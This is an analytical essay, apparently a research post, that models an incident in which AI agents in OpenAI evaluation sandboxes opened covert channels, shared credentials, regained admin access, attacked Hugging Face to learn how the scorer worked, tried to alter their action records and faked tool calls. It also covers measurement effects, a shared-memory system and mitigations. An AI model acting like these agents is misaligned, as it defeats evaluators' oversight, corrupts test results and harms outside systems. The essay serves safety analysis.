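The following graphs are a reconstruction from the two reports. For each run i, let Qᵢ be the task, Dᵢ the agent's decisions and Uᵢ its score. Let S be the package service and W the systems outside the sandboxes. Under the evaluators' assumptions, the graph has the arrows Qᵢ → Dᵢ, Qᵢ → Uᵢ, Dᵢ → Uᵢ and S → Dᵢ. In this graph, all the runs depend on S, but no agent can change S in a way that affects another agent. Each agent is therefore isolated, and its part of the graph is a subgame.

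The reports support a graph that adds the arrows Dᵢ → S, Dᵢ → W and W → Dⱼ, where j is another run. If each time step has its own copy of every variable, with a prime marking the later copies, the graph contains the path Dᵢ → S → Dⱼ → S′ → Dᵢ′ → Uᵢ. An agent could ask for help and later use the answer to raise its own score, so both inward and outward isolation fail.

| Path | In the assumed graph | What the reports describe |
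|---|---|---|
| One agent → package service → another agent | Absent | The message board |
| One agent → outside systems → another agent | Absent | Files and credentials shared through external sites |
| Scoring of one run → board → another agent | Absent | Partial information about how the scorer ran |
| Communication in training → reward → weights → agents in the evaluation | Absent | Training that reinforced the use of improvised channels |

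The path through training predates the evaluation. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to add their own. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' reasoning and found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data agents were not supposed to share, increased sharply.

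Heavy use by agents made the package service fail, and OpenAI replaced it on 6 July. This erased the messages but left both the arrow Dᵢ → S and whatever the model had learned in training. Within two days, agents had found another way to leave messages in the new service. Fox makes the general point that the effect of a change in a multi-agent system depends on how the agents adapt their strategies to it.

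The channel also connected different models. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service, and used it to regain administrator access.

### What the agents were looking for

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags without exploiting the specified flaws. They could have passed by submitting these flags. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented this check.

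The agents' subjective diagram therefore had an arrow from the record to the score that the objective diagram lacked. They spent much of their later work trying to get around a check that did not exist. Some tried to alter their records, and others tried to replace the target programs with easier ones. By 13 July they had found no general way around the check they imagined.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had AI agents read the records of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and label each attacker's reasons, allowing more than one. The AI readers labelled 97 attackers as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When they chose one main reason for each attacker, it was the scorer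 for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The two accounts overlap, because another agent's record could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail. Their AI readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These readers often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked tool calls, although the ones the researchers found were small tests.

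Researchers could help separate the motives by truthfully telling one group of agents that the scorer checks only the flag, then seeing whether they still attack. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, they would lose most of their reason to attack. Wijk and colleagues could not run new experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

### Agents that gave up their own scores

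Some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn how to pass. In some cases, an agent arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after its own run had ended. No path leads from that information to the agent's own score, so a diagram with a separate utility for each agent shows no incentive to send it.

A diagram that treats all the agents as one, with the sum of their scores as the utility, does contain such a path. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment would eliminate that chance but raise each of 300 other agents' chances by one percentage point. The agent's own expected score falls by 0.05, while the total rises by 2.95.

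OpenAI's models learn in training to divide work among copies of themselves using an official collaboration tool, and OpenAI believes that this habit carried over to improvised channels. The agents' reasoning does not fully fit either diagram. Many of the volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway because a flag already appeared in their records, so the experiment seemed to carry little risk for them. One agent that had prepared an experiment cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

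### What lost isolation does to measurement

Evaluators run a test many times because independent errors tend to cancel out. All the runs of one model share its weights, but this common cause is harmless because the evaluators are measuring that model. In the assumed graph, the runs are independent once the model, the package service and the tasks are fixed. The board adds the path Dᵢ → S → Dⱼ, which fixing the model does not block.

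If every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, then n runs estimate the average score as precisely as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that ρ is 0.05, a figure chosen for illustration. For 1,200 runs, the denominator is 60.95, so they carry about as much information as 20 independent runs. If half the runs succeed, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 22 percentage points instead of 3. Adding more runs would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

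Smaller groups would help much more. If each group of 20 runs had its own copy of the package service, with the same correlation within groups and none between them, the 1,200 runs would be equivalent to about 615 independent runs.

The average can also be wrong. Suppose ten agents have the same task and each would solve it alone with probability 0.1. If they share any solution they find, all ten pass whenever at least one succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The measured success rate rises from 10 to 65 per cent, although no agent has become more capable. Communication can also lower scores. In the incident, some agents crashed their own runs while experimenting for the group.

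Correlation also matters for judging how dangerous a model is. Most of the 700 attackers joined after other agents had found a way into Hugging Face and posted it on the board. The number of attackers is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent working alone would start such an attack.

### Shared memory by design

Many multi-agent systems share memory on purpose. *CAIRN* (Xu, Jia et al., 2026) describes one in which agents record their findings in a common graph. One agent reads the graph and proposes investigations, each linked to the findings that motivated it. Worker agents carry out these investigations and add what they discover to the graph.

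The researchers compared this system with a single agent on 52 maths and cybersecurity tasks. On the 17 tasks that took the single agent the most effort, the shared graph cut the average solving time from 47 to 25 minutes and was faster on 13. It also used 3.7 times as many tokens on average. It was faster on only 5 of the other 35 tasks.

Part of the gain probably came from working in parallel. On one maths problem, the system took 97 minutes running one session at a time and 27 minutes when it could run six at once. The comparison with a single agent therefore does not show how much the shared memory contributed.

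Even in a system like this, some work benefits from isolation. In one run, two workers independently checked the same pair of prime numbers before the system used the result. If each check has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, both checks are wrong 1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if the second worker copies the first.

If a finding in the shared graph turns out to be false, a worker can add a correction, and the planning agent can drop investigations that relied on the finding. Stores that don't link findings to the investigations that relied on them are harder to repair. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override new evidence if the system retrieves the summary more readily and nothing marks it as out of date. Private information can also leak from one user to another if the system doesn't enforce limits on who can use it.

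The agents on the unsanctioned board corrected some errors. One agent predicted from very little data when their sandboxes would next restart, and others quickly showed that it was wrong. But the false belief about the scorer lasted, because an agent had to submit an answer to test it, and its run ended before it could learn the result and tell the others.

The agents also had trouble identifying who had written a message. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature would only have confirmed who wrote the message, so it would not have stopped agents from spreading the false belief about the scorer, which they sincerely held.

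### Closing the channels

By late August 2026, OpenAI had removed the package service from its research sandboxes and was restricting their access to other networks. It was also isolating or replacing the services that sandboxes could still reach. It was adding separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider computing cluster, so a channel can stay closed even if agents get past one layer. These measures target the arrows Dᵢ → S and Dᵢ → W.

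OpenAI also expanded its use of models that monitor agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says that this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but staff would still have had to act on it. On 27 June, an alert had already led staff to an earlier board, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

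Other measures are meant to change what agents do when a channel is open. OpenAI plans to penalise misaligned behaviour more consistently in training and to train models to resist messages from unverified sources. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software from its coding product, Codex, reduced agents' tendency to break into infrastructure outside the task by more than 99 per cent. Those tests measured agents' behaviour under particular instructions, so they do not show that the sandboxes would contain agents that behaved differently.
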